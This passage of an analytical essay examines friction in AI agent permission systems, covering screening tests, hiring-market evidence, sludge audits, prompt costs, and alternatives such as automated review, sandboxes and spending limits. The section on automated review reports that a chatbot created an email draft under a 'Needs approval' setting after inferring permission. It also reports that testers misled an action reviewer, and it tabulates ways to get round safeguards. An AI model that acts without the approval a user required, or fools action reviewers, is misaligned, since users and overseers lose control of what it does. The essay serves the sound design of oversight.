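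AI can stop a test from screening out careless users even if they still find it harder than others do. In the earlier example of expert, casual and careless users, the test worked because it cost careless users 35 and everyone else 2. Suppose AI cuts the cost for careless users to 5. They now take the test and delegate, and total welfare falls from 1,720 to 1,020, below the 1,280 under free access. The company could make the test about six times as long, raising its cost to 31 for careless users and 12.4 for everyone else. That would keep careless users out again, but it would also deter casual users, and welfare would reach only 1,104.

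*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) finds a similar problem in job applications. Suppose being seen as able is worth 10 units of effort to an applicant, and each page of an application takes an able person 2 units and a less able person 5. Two pages are enough to deter the less able, and they take an able applicant 4 units. If AI lowers the effort per page to 1 and 1.5 units, deterring the less able takes nearly seven pages, which raises able applicants' total effort to about 6.7 units. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) reaches a similar result for workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able workers buy none of it and work harder than they did before.

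### What happened to job applications

On Freelancer.com, workers apply for small jobs by offering a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 2.7 million applications for coding jobs from 2021 to mid-2024, using a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job. Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. The friction was small, since workers spent an average of a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal. But those who spent longer wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job successfully.

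After ChatGPT, employers gave much less weight to tailoring. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that employers had valued an extra point on the tailoring score as much as a price cut of about $9, and now valued it as much as a cut of about $3. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored. The average job also attracted 63 applications instead of 29.

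Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied how that tool's arrival in April 2023 affected the same platform. Workers who had tailored their letters least benefited most. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which were which, so workers who still wrote every letter by hand got less credit for it.

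The overall damage may have been modest. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often, but the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1 percent, partly because nobody spent time writing proposals. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring or wages after the tool's launch. Losing a screen could matter more for agents, because a careless user may harm people who had no say in the decision, whereas an employer who picks a weak programmer bears most of the loss.

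### When the best rule ignores the report

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, work out how much an employer should rely on material that applicants can inflate. The employer has a fixed number of places. It can see each applicant's observable quality *z*, which sums up things like credentials and work history. It can't see the applicant's latent quality *x*, which also matters for the job, or their ability to inflate a report, *θ*, which doesn't. The applicant submits a report *r*, such as a cover letter or a take-home assignment, at a cost of

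c((r − x)₊ / θ)

The plus sign means that a negative gap counts as zero, so a report at or below the applicant's true quality carries no penalty. The penalty rises faster the further the report goes above true quality, but it is smaller for applicants with a high *θ* who exaggerate by the same amount. A place is worth 1 to every applicant. Among applicants with the same observable quality, *x* and *θ* are unrelated.

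Suppose the cost is the square of the term in brackets. An applicant will then accept a cost of up to 1 for a guaranteed job, so the highest report worth submitting is *x + θ*. The employer can't tell whether a high report comes from quality or from skill at inflating.

The harm from this depends on how much *θ* varies. Suppose *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, *θ* is spread evenly over a range of width *s*, and the employer sets a requirement that half the applicants meet.

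| Spread of *θ* (*s*) | Chance that the worst applicant passes | Chance that the best applicant passes | Average *x* of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 45% | 55% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0.50 |

Picking applicants at random would give an average of 0.50, so at a spread of 100 the report is nearly useless. It makes no difference where the range of *θ* starts, because if AI raised everyone's *θ* by 50, the employer could raise the requirement by 50 and choose the same people as before. The screen fails because some applicants become much better at inflating than others.

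Qian and Yu prove that no cleverer rule avoids this, even one that offers different odds of a job for different reports. The main step in the proof compares two applicants with the same observable quality, one with a higher *x* and the other with a higher *θ*. Under any rule, the better applicant's chance of getting the job can exceed the other's by at most

c(difference in x / difference in θ)

If their quality differs by 0.5 and their ability to inflate differs by 1, the limit is 25 percentage points. If their ability to inflate differs by 10 instead, the limit falls to 0.25 percentage points. So as *θ* spreads out, the best rule gets closer to choosing on observable quality alone, which Qian and Yu call "strategic feature collapse".

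### A costly route for a few

Reports can still add a little to welfare. Under some further assumptions, Qian and Yu show that this gain is at most about *D/s* when the spread *s* is large, where *D* is a constant that depends on the market. Doubling the spread therefore roughly halves the maximum gain.

A simple "dual-track" rule captures nearly all of this gain. The employer admits applicants with high observable quality without asking for a report. It offers the burdensome reporting route only to some of the applicants it would otherwise reject. It also raises the cutoff for direct admission slightly to keep the number of places the same.

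The costly route works only if people can inflate only so far. Suppose nobody's *θ* is above 20 and the requirement is 20.6. Then only applicants with an *x* of at least 0.6 can profitably meet it. An applicant with an *x* of 0.9 can do so if their *θ* is at least 19.7. The route admits no bad applicants, but it misses most good ones because they aren't skilled enough at inflating. If the people the employer would otherwise reject have no such limit, *D* is zero.

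Even when the route works, it places a heavy burden on the people who use it. For the applicant with an *x* of 0.9, that burden equals between 97 and 100 percent of what the place is worth to them. The benefit to society can also be tiny. In one of Qian and Yu's worked examples, welfare is 1.375 without reports, and using them adds about 5/(512*s*), or roughly 0.001 when the spread *s* is 10.

An employer that ignores applicants' costs may keep asking for reports anyway. Qian and Yu construct a case in which the employer hires exactly the same people with or without the reports, yet applicants spend almost the full value of the jobs on qualifying. Similarly, a provider could keep a quiz that no longer screens anyone, since it takes users' time rather than the provider's.

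### From hiring to delegation

If the model were applied to AI agents, *z* would be what the provider already knows about a user, *x* would be how carefully the user supervises an agent, and *r* might be a quiz score or a written justification. A dual-track gate would let users with good observable records delegate at once and offer some of the others a demanding test. However, the model is about hiring, and several of its assumptions may not hold for delegation to agents.

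A software company doesn't have a fixed number of places. This probably matters little for the collapse, because applicants' choices, not the number of places, limit how far a better applicant can pull ahead. But the company would have to compare each user's gain with the harm that user might do, instead of with the value of the applicant they displaced.

The company also needs something useful to observe. An employer that stops relying on cover letters can still look at applicants' work histories, but a provider that knows only a new user's email address and card number would have to admit nearly everyone or nearly no one.

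Qian and Yu's most doubtful assumption is that skill at using AI to inflate a result is unrelated to care in supervising an agent. People who are good at getting an AI to pass a quiz may also be good at supervising an agent, so passing would still be a good sign. But people who hand the quiz to a chatbot may also hand over everything else without checking, which would make passing a bad sign. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, but that evidence doesn't directly test their assumption.

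A quiz also has a maximum score, whereas in the model the employer can keep demanding higher reports. Once every user's AI gets full marks, the provider can't require a higher score. A quiz can therefore fail to screen users even if everyone has the same AI and *θ* doesn't vary.

### Interviews

A provider could instead require something that users must do themselves. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a required interview on about 3,300 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. Some applicants only had to click a link to confirm their interest, and 85 percent did. Others had to record answers to five questions with no interviewer present, and only 40 percent did. The recorded interview therefore reduced the share who continued by more than half. Of the 94 people invited to a live video interview, 68 percent took part.

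*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) attributes the 53 percent drop to an interview evaluated by AI and says the drop was concentrated among the most qualified applicants and women. The original results only partly support this. About half of the people invited to record an interview were told that humans would assess it. Telling applicants that AI would assess it lowered completion by only about 3 more percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the best-qualified applicants, completion fell by between 38 and 53 points, depending on how Avery and colleagues measured qualifications. The recorded interview drove away many strong applicants, but not consistently a larger share of them than of other applicants. Women were about 5 points less likely than men to complete it.

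Effort doesn't seem to explain the drop either. In a follow-up survey, people expected recorded and live interviews to take about the same time and effort. But they thought the recorded interview was less fair and that their chances were worse because the employer had invited more people to it. A permission step could put people off in the same way if it looks like a trap or a formality.

Aka and colleagues ran two experiments with a 30 to 40 minute AI interview, which only about a quarter of invited applicants completed. In one, applicants shortlisted by employers who required the interview were 20 percentage points more likely to pass a final interview with a human, though the margin of error was about 23 points. In the other, all applicants had completed the AI interview, and the researchers varied only whether recruiters saw a report on it. Shortlisted applicants passed the final interview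 46 percent of the time if recruiters had seen the report and 29 percent if they hadn't. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from the information in the report rather than the effort of being interviewed.

The effort of completing the AI interview seems to have selected for motivation. Five months later, 21 percent of applicants who completed the interview and failed it reported a new job, compared with 16 percent of those who never completed it. Requiring users to go through a long process before they can delegate to an agent might similarly select those keenest to delegate, who may not be the most careful.

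### Presence, money and past conduct

Requiring people to turn up in person makes it harder for an AI to take their place. Cetemen and Ozdenoren note that the accountancy body ACCA moved its exams to test centres from March 2026, wherever it had centres, because it was worried about the security of remote exams.

Programming contests provide some evidence that supervision helps. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open programming practice site where nobody enforces limits on AI, and looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, unless they appeared on the rosters of elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Among recent entrants who reached one of these contests, a larger shift toward AI-style practice was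 associated with higher team scores. Yao suggests that some people learn from AI while others let it do the work, and that supervised qualifying rounds admit mainly the first group. But Yao couldn't observe AI use directly, and the result for team scores could plausibly be due to chance.

A supervised test excludes people who live far from a test centre or can't leave a job or a child for half a day. Having to travel probably doesn't improve selection, since a longer trip didn't in Indonesia. A test that bans AI also can't measure how well someone supervises an agent. Qiu and colleagues mention a more relevant test that Google is piloting, in which job candidates debug code with an AI assistant and interviewers judge how well they instruct it and check its answers.

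The risk of losing money is another cost that an AI can't easily remove. Suppose users must leave a deposit of 160, which they lose if their agent harms someone. If careless users have a one in five chance of losing it and everyone else has a one in a hundred chance, the deposit costs careless users 32 on average and everyone else 1.6. That would be enough to separate the three kinds of users in the earlier example, however good their AI is at quizzes. But the deposit works only if careless users know they are careless and the provider can detect the harm. It also shuts out careful people who can't spare 160.

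A record of past conduct is harder to produce overnight, but relying on one shuts out newcomers. Before ChatGPT, about 71 percent of the workers in Galdin and Silbert's Freelancer.com data applied for jobs without ever having won one on the platform. After the AI writing tool arrived, the correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22 percent. But reputation was a poor substitute for the lost signal, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything else employers could see about workers explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

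### When AI removes sludge

Many steps never screened well, so it is good that AI can complete them. In *Levels of Friction*, the blogger thezvi argues that friction is bad by default and welcomes AI that handles paperwork and phone calls. The exception is "load bearing" friction, which something useful depends on. For example, a shop can offer generous refunds because asking for one is annoying enough that most requests are honest. If agents make requests effortless, the shop may have to change its policy. When some friction is necessary, thezvi would rather people pay money than spend time.

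AI can improve an ordeal that is hardest on the people it is meant to let through. In the earlier model of two types, a form was no better than free access if the intended recipients found it five times as burdensome as everyone else did. If AI explained the confusing questions so that both types found the form equally burdensome, a form just long enough to deter the unintended type would raise welfare from −5 to 15. However, narrowing the differences between people also weakens an ordeal that the intended recipients found easier than others did.

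The same can happen at a gate for agents. In the example with three kinds of users, uniform friction of 10 drove away only the casual users. If an AI removed this friction for everyone by completing the step, the casual users would return and welfare would rise from 400 to 1,280. A provider that notices more people getting through a gate should therefore check whether the newcomers' agents do more harm than existing users' agents before making the gate harder to pass.

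## What does friction cost, and who pays?

A permission step can keep taking users' time long after it has stopped screening anyone. Companies rarely publish how much time their steps take, but the US government has to estimate how long its forms take. *Sludge and Ordeals* (Sunstein, 2019) reports that Americans spent 9.78 billion hours on federal paperwork in 2015, or about 30 hours per resident. Three quarters of that time went to paperwork for the Treasury, which collects taxes. At $20 an hour, the total is worth $196 billion.

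These hours leave out people who meant to fill in a form and never did. Sunstein describes a study of mail-in rebates in which customers thought they had about an 80 percent chance of sending in the form within 30 days. Only 31 percent did. Reminders made no difference, and neither did telling customers how few people had sent in the form before. When the researchers removed a page that customers had to print and sign, 54 percent sent it in. Users who plan to write standing rules for an agent later may overestimate their chances of doing so just as much.

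Sunstein accepts that friction can serve five legitimate aims: checking whether people qualify, slowing down rash decisions, protecting privacy and security, directing scarce goods to the people who want them most, and collecting useful data. But he concludes that these defences are usually "far more attractive in principle than in practice". Governments often already hold the information they ask for. American school districts, for example, use existing records to enrol more than 11 million poor children in free school meals without an application. He calls sludge a "singularly crude" way to direct benefits to the needy, because it favours people with time to spare. He is more favourable to small checks on impulse, such as asking whether someone really wants to delete a file.

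His conclusion rests on examples, since nobody has systematically checked which federal forms are worth the trouble. He also suggests an exception: because paperwork acts like a tax, the government perhaps shouldn't try too hard to reduce it for cigarette companies. The same could be said of friction on delegation that harms other people, although friction, unlike a tax, raises no money.

You therefore can't tell whether a step is good or bad from how much friction it involves. *Nudge, not sludge* (Thaler, 2018) makes a similar distinction between nudges, which steer people towards choices that are better by their own standards without removing any options, and sludge, which makes good choices harder. *Sludge Audits* (Sunstein, 2020) sorts designs by whether they make something easy or hard and whether that helps or hurts. For agents, the four combinations might look like this.

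| | Makes something easier | Makes something harder |
|---|---|---|
| Helps | Letting the agent read a project's files without asking | Asking before the agent deletes the only copy of a file |
| Hurts | Offering to allow every future command with one click | Requiring a questionnaire that any chatbot can fill in |

### How many mistakes are acceptable?

Making a benefit easier to claim usually means that some people who don't qualify will receive it. Sunstein and Gosset (2020), in *Optimal Sludge?*, describe two views of this trade-off. A consequentialist weighs the good done for eligible people against the cost of paying ineligible ones. A legalist thinks paying people whom the law excludes is wrong in itself, and that helping more eligible people can't make up for it.

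Sunstein uses a hypothetical case to show that counting errors isn't enough to judge automatic enrolment. In his example, the change would reach 200,000 more eligible people but also 200,001 ineligible ones. A consequentialist might gladly accept it if the ineligible people are nearly as poor as the eligible ones, while a strict legalist would reject it even if it enrolled only a handful of ineligible people.

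In Sunstein and Gosset's pilot survey, the overwhelming majority favoured letting in ineligible people if that was necessary to reach eligible ones, unless the number of ineligible people was very high. But people may also find friction reassuring. *Does Administrative Burden Influence Public Support for Government Programs* (2019) reports a survey experiment on cash welfare for poor American families. People supported the program more when they learned how hard it was to claim, perhaps because they took the difficulty as a sign that recipients deserved the money. Permission steps might reassure an agent company's customers in the same way, whether or not they prevent harm.

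The survey result may not carry over to agents, because a careless user can do far more damage than an ineligible welfare recipient. Suppose a company removes a gate and gets 1,000 new careful users, who each gain 20, and 100 careless ones, who each do a net harm of 150. Total welfare rises by 5,000. If each careless user does a net harm of 250 instead, total welfare falls by 5,000.

### Auditing permission prompts

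Sunstein proposes that institutions carry out regular "sludge audits", in which they list the burdens they impose, drop outdated ones, choose the least burdensome way of reaching each goal, and check that the benefits justify what remains. Sixteen governments in 14 countries have tried such audits, according to the OECD's *Fixing frictions* (2024). The OECD counts time, stress and stigma as burdens, along with the trouble of finding information, choosing between options and understanding requirements. Permission systems can impose most of these burdens. A user may have to find the right menu, choose between similarly named modes and work out what a command does, and may then worry about having approved it.

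The easiest cost to estimate is the time spent answering prompts. Anthropic says developers are prompted to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. The table assumes 100 prompts a day, 220 working days a year and time worth €40 an hour.

| Time per prompt | Hours per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 31 | €1,200 |
| 8 seconds, as in Yan's study of a simulated day | 49 | €2,000 |
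| 33 seconds, as with the prompt that stated the consequence in Hossain and colleagues' experiment | 202 | €8,100 |

Even at five seconds a prompt, a developer would spend about as long on prompts as the average American spends on federal paperwork. The clearest prompts would take up more than five working weeks, so a company could realistically use them for only a small share of actions.

Interruptions can delay work for much longer than the approvals themselves take. An agent that stops at midnight for a five-second approval may sit idle until morning because nobody is there to give it. The robotics company Nuro uses Claude Code's auto mode to let research agents work through the night.

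Anthropic also reports that, at business customers that have adopted auto mode, developers who use it ship about 25 percent more code changes. This doesn't show that removing prompts caused the difference, because Anthropic gives no method or control group, and the most productive developers may have switched first. Suppose auto mode users ship ten changes a week and other developers ship eight, a gap of 25 percent. If the auto mode users already shipped nine before they switched, the mode added only about 11 percent. Randomly choosing which teams get auto mode first would give a better estimate.

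More code also isn't always better. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines when users left the coding to the agent, compared with 0.12 when people wrote the code themselves. People may give agents different kinds of work from what they do themselves, so this comparison isn't causal either. But an audit that counts the extra code should also count the work of fixing it.

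Without any permission prompts, users would still have to supervise their agents. In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted or corrected the agent after about half of their instructions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervision mentally demanding.

### Costs that leave no record

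Users never delegate some tasks because answering the permission prompts would take up the time saved. Suppose a task takes five minutes by hand. Explaining it to an agent takes one minute, and the agent then asks for permission eight times. At eight seconds a prompt, delegating takes the user about two minutes and saves three. At 33 seconds a prompt, it takes nearly five and a half minutes, so a sensible user does the task by hand. The company then records no refused prompt or abandoned session, and nobody counts the three minutes the user could have saved.

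A company could estimate this loss by removing a step for some users at random and seeing what additional tasks they delegate. The effect might be large. Sunstein cites an experiment that offered parents text messages about their children's progress at school. About 1 percent signed up through the ordinary process, 8 percent signed up through a simpler one, and 96 percent stayed enrolled when the school signed them up automatically. The last figure probably includes parents who didn't care either way, so it overstates how many wanted the messages but were put off by the sign-up process.

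Unnecessary prompts also use up attention that users need for important ones, so even a harmless prompt that takes a second to dismiss can do damage. Suppose someone can read 20 prompts a day carefully, and two of the prompts they get each day are risky. If they get 100 prompts and can't tell in advance which to read, they will miss both risky ones on nearly two days in three. With 40 prompts, they will miss both on about one day in four, and with 20 they can read them all.

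Wu and colleagues found signs that developers save their attention for things other than approving an agent's actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, did this more often than other developers. These are self-reports, but they suggest that teaching users about the risks won't be enough.

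Tired users can also make lasting mistakes. Salerno and colleagues warn that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because users may be approving out of fatigue. A product that offers to stop asking after ten quick approvals may turn a tired user's choices into a standing rule.

### Who finds the steps hardest?

Sunstein argues that paperwork and other sludge weigh heavily on people who are busy, disabled or elderly, as well as on poor people. He adds that women do a disproportionate share of household administration, such as arranging meals and childcare. Agents could take over much of this work, but the people who would gain most from delegating it may have the least time to learn how.

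Blind people could also gain a great deal. They often use screen readers, which turn on-screen content into speech or braille. *Morae* (2025) cites research showing that agents can make computer tasks simpler than they are with a screen reader. But agents have not always been reliable enough. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) followed eight blind people who used an agent on their own computers for three weeks. GPT-5, the best of the five models tested, successfully carried out 52.5 percent of their 1,258 commands. Newer models would probably do better.

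Suppose an agent asks for permission ten times during a task. Each prompt is likely to take longer to answer with a screen reader, but the task itself may take much longer too.

| | Sighted user | Blind user |
|---|---|---|
| Time to do the task by hand | 3 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time per prompt | 8 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Time spent on prompts | 80 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Time saved if the agent succeeds | 100 seconds | 11 minutes |
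| Average time saved if half of attempts fail | 10 seconds | 3.5 minutes |

With these invented numbers, the blind user bears three times the burden but still has much more reason to delegate, so a few extra prompts would make the sighted user give up first. An entry gate that doesn't work with a screen reader is much worse because it shuts out the blind user no matter how much they would gain from delegating.

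Other gates can shut people out in the same way. An identity document check may take most users a minute, but Sunstein cites an estimate that about 11 percent of Americans, and about 25 percent of African Americans, have no state-issued photo identification. People without the document can't pass by trying harder, so the check doesn't measure how carefully they would delegate.

Removing every prompt wouldn't serve these users well either. *Morae* describes a week-long field study with four blind or low-vision people. One request was to add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to a shopping cart, and the agent chose one without asking, although several products fitted the request. A sighted shopper might have noticed the others on the page, but a blind shopper is more likely to depend on the agent to mention them. Pausing to offer the choice would have given the shopper useful information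 and control. Auditors should therefore ask disabled users which prompts they want to keep and how long each one takes.

### What does the company gain?

The company that chooses the friction usually doesn't bear most of the burden. Sunstein gives the example of a phone company that advertises a $200 rebate and is pleased when customers forget to send in the form. In another example, a television network lets people subscribe with about one click but makes them phone and wait to cancel. An auditor could make the same comparison for an agent by counting the steps needed to give it access to a bank account and the steps needed to revoke that access.

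A company might add prompts to shift blame. Suppose a risky kind of action does €10,000 of damage a month, and the company would have to pay for half of it. The company adds a prompt that prevents 14 percent of the damage, or €1,400, but takes €3,000 of users' time. If a click makes users responsible for whatever they approve, the company saves €5,000 in compensation, while society as a whole loses €1,600. Whether a click would shift responsibility depends on the law and the contract, but companies that hope it might still have a reason to add prompts that hardly anyone reads.

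A company may also remove too many prompts, since people tend to use an agent more when delegating is easier. Suppose a different prompt takes €3,000 of users' time and prevents €4,000 of damage to people outside the company. Removing it would please users and might bring in more business, but society would lose a net €1,000.

Anthropic had commercial reasons to make auto mode the default, including longer sessions and more work completed. It also made the change easy to accept by showing some people who had chosen a different default a one-time prompt asking whether they wanted to switch. But Anthropic took on some of the cost by no longer charging users on several plans for the extra computing that automated review needs. Although the change served Anthropic's interests, it was probably also good for users who had been approving prompts without reading them.

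### Should the law require friction?

Frischmann and Benesch (2023) argue in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction* that digital products have too little friction. They say the push for efficiency has hidden social harms, because people who click through everything get less practice at thinking, deciding and dealing with each other. Among other measures, they suggest a delay before a social media post appears, or a question that tests whether someone understands what they are agreeing to. They don't value friction for its own sake, and they object to companies that use it selectively, such as in phone settings designed to keep location tracking on.

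Frischmann and Benesch also argue that American free speech law can allow such rules. Cities may ban megaphones at night or require a permit for a march, as long as the rule doesn't depend on what people say. Courts judge these rules less strictly than rules that target particular content. Frischmann and Benesch consider online versions, including delays based on how distant the sender and recipient are in a social network. By the same reasoning, a law could make an agent wait before writing to strangers, but courts would judge a law that delayed only political messages much more strictly.

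The argument for requiring friction by law is strongest where delegation harms people who never agreed to it. In that case, neither the user nor the company has enough reason to add friction, and a company that adds it alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. A law would apply to both companies. Making someone reflect before delegating is harder to justify when the task is unlikely to harm others, such as renewing their library books.

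An hour-by-hour audit would also miss some of what worries Frischmann and Benesch, because people could lose the habit of making their own decisions too gradually for any single skipped prompt to show it. But a required click won't necessarily preserve that habit. Frischmann and Benesch themselves complain that online contracts lead people to click "I agree" automatically, and many users already treat permission prompts the same way. A comprehension question would demand more thought, unless users asked a chatbot for the answer.

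Legal requirements are also hard to remove once people have learned to click through them. Sunstein calls for regular reviews of old burdens. A law could apply this idea by making a required permission step expire after two years unless companies or regulators show that the step still changes what people approve.

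## When should limits, automatic checks or earned access replace friction?

A provider that drops a permission prompt still has to keep the agent from emptying a bank account. It can have a model check each action, cap the agent's spending, confine the agent to an isolated part of the computer, or make its mistakes reversible. It can also widen access as a good record builds up, make someone pay for damage, or ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step.

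We can judge all of these, and prompts too, by the same four questions.

| | Does it separate harmful from harmless? | What does it cost harmless use? | How can people or agents get round it? | Who answers for errors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | Only if the user reads and understands them | Time and attention for every action | Clicking without reading, bypass mode | Usually the user who clicked |
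| Automated review | Often, though it misses some cases | Some computing and a few wrong refusals | Misleading the reviewer | Often unclear |
| Hard limits | No, but they cap the damage | Blocks legitimate actions above the limit | Splitting one action into many | Whoever set the limit |
| Sandbox and undo | No, but they make many mistakes harmless | Set-up time and lost functions | Acting outside the sandbox | Whoever promised the undo |
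| Earned access | Only if past tasks resemble future ones | Newcomers wait | Building a record on easy tasks | Whoever widened the access |
| Liability and deposits | Only if people can foresee the harm | Money tied up, higher prices | Hiding harm, having nothing to lose | Whoever the law or contract names |
| Plan review | Partly, before work starts | One longer decision | Departing from the plan | The user, for what the plan showed |

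No method does well on every question, so the useful comparison is between combinations.

### How automated review works

In auto mode, Claude Code puts an action through up to three steps. It first applies fixed rules, which let it read and search files without review because this can't change anything, and it follows any narrow rules the user has written, such as one that allows a tool for tidying code. It then allows edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them later. Finally, it sends most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block them.

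The classifier may check an action twice. Anthropic instructs it to lean towards blocking on the first check, when it answers only yes or no. In the company's test, the first check alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary actions. The second check, in which the model reasons before answering, cleared nearly all of these, but it also cleared some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

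The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the pages it has read. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. But the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 123, the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

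When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The user has to step in only after repeated blocks, and if nobody is available at that point, the session ends.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Household requests leave as much room for this mistake. "Sort out the electricity bill" could mean paying it, disputing it or changing supplier, and a better model can't determine which the user meant if the user never said.

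OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can work without touching the rest of the computer. The agent has no network access there by default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A second agent reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. Of these, 9,280 stay in the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the reviewer approves 713 and refuses seven. Codex finds a safer way in four of the refused cases and asks the user in the other three.

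The sandbox removes 93 percent of the decisions that a person or model would otherwise have to make. But the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. They don't treat the reviewer as a guarantee of security. A sandbox would also help a household agent less than a programming agent, because a household agent has to act outside it to pay people or write to them.

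### Constant requests or an opaque check

Michael and Roesner object that users often have to choose between constant requests and an opaque check. Their clearest example is the Claude chatbot, which offered three settings for each permission when they tested it: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The other two settings allowed everything or nothing, so users had no way to make it ask every time.

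Although an unwanted draft harms nobody, users who picked "Needs approval" believed they had kept the decision, and they couldn't know which other actions would go ahead without their approval. Codex did better because its switch for automated review was visible and off by default, although it covered every tool at once. ChatGPT's extra check narrowed the agent's permissions instead of widening them. It blocked an email that the researchers had worded like an attack.

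This is a good objection to the way companies have built automated review, but a better design could meet much of it. The user could set fixed limits on what the agent may do, and the reviewer could refuse or escalate actions within those limits but never allow anything beyond them. A readable log would show what the reviewer had approved. But none of the 21 academic proposals that Michael and Roesner reviewed combined little effort for the user, precisely defined rules and enforcement that works the same way every time. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

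### Limits on amounts and destinations

When its own staff use Codex, OpenAI lets it connect to expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*. People therefore need to review only the unfamiliar destinations.

A limit caps losses even when nobody can tell a good action from a bad one. If an agent may spend €100 a day and a scammer takes control of it, the household can lose at most €100 that day. But if nobody looks at the account for a month, the loss can reach €3,000, so someone still needs to read the statement.

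Spending caps don't limit the harm a message can do. Michael and Roesner cite a *Guardian* report from September 2026 that Meta's Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to his house.

### What an undo button can and can't do

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest how much freedom to allow in each.

| Class | Household example | Suggested rule |
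|---|---|---|
| No effect | Reading a bill | Act freely |
| Restorable | Moving a letter to another folder | Act, then notify the user |
| Compensable | Buying something the shop will refund | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Locking someone out of an account | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Telling a stranger the home address | Never act alone |

The household examples are ours. It can be hard to decide which category an action belongs in. Sufi reviewed 148 software tools with an AI's help, and only 75 of the ratings matched the draft labels. Many of the differences depended on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might already have seen the change.

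Undoing a mistake can also create a new one. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased whatever someone else had added since. A more careful method kept the later addition if it was in a different paragraph, but left the decision to a person if both changes were on the same line. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a way to reverse earlier decisions in only 27 of 435 works. Ways to reverse outside effects such as payments were even rarer.

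Sorting actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce the number of prompts. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks. Their system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule based on whether the agent was reading or writing. A pre-approved budget for refundable actions might have lowered their system's total, but the replay didn't include one. A rule that asked only about the most severe actions would have asked 1,087 times. But in 29 recorded attacks, that rule would have asked about the harmful action in only nine, compared with 18 for the read/write rule and all 29 for their system. Their system's advantage over the read/write rule depended on treating website visits as possible data leaks.

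### How long a record has to be

A provider can widen access as a track record grows. Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping transactions and requiring oversight for agents with little reputation, while letting trusted agents work with little intervention. They also note that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only easy tasks. Similarly, a user could have an agent renew a hundred library books before requesting bank access for it. A provider can prevent this by keeping a separate record for each kind of action.

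Rare harm is a bigger problem because it takes a long record to rule out. If an agent makes *n* payments without a mistake, we can be about 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*, assuming that each payment carries the same independent risk. To show that fewer than one payment in 1,000 goes wrong, the agent would need to make about 3,000 payments without a mistake. A household that pays ten bills a month would take 25 years to make that many.

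Ten thousand such households would make that many payments in about a day, but their combined record would mostly reflect the agent's behaviour and reveal little about how carefully any one family supervises it. Earned access is therefore better for deciding which agents should have more freedom than for deciding which users should, unless users make mistakes often enough for them to show up quickly. Updates to the agent can also make an old record misleading, so a provider needs to be able to withdraw access as quickly as it granted it. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" that cancel permissions when an agent's reputation drops or its behaviour looks suspicious.

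For data permissions, Wu and colleagues propose an assistant that uses a person's past decisions to predict new ones. This could spare people many repeated questions, but the assistant would also learn from approvals they gave because they were tired.

### Making someone pay

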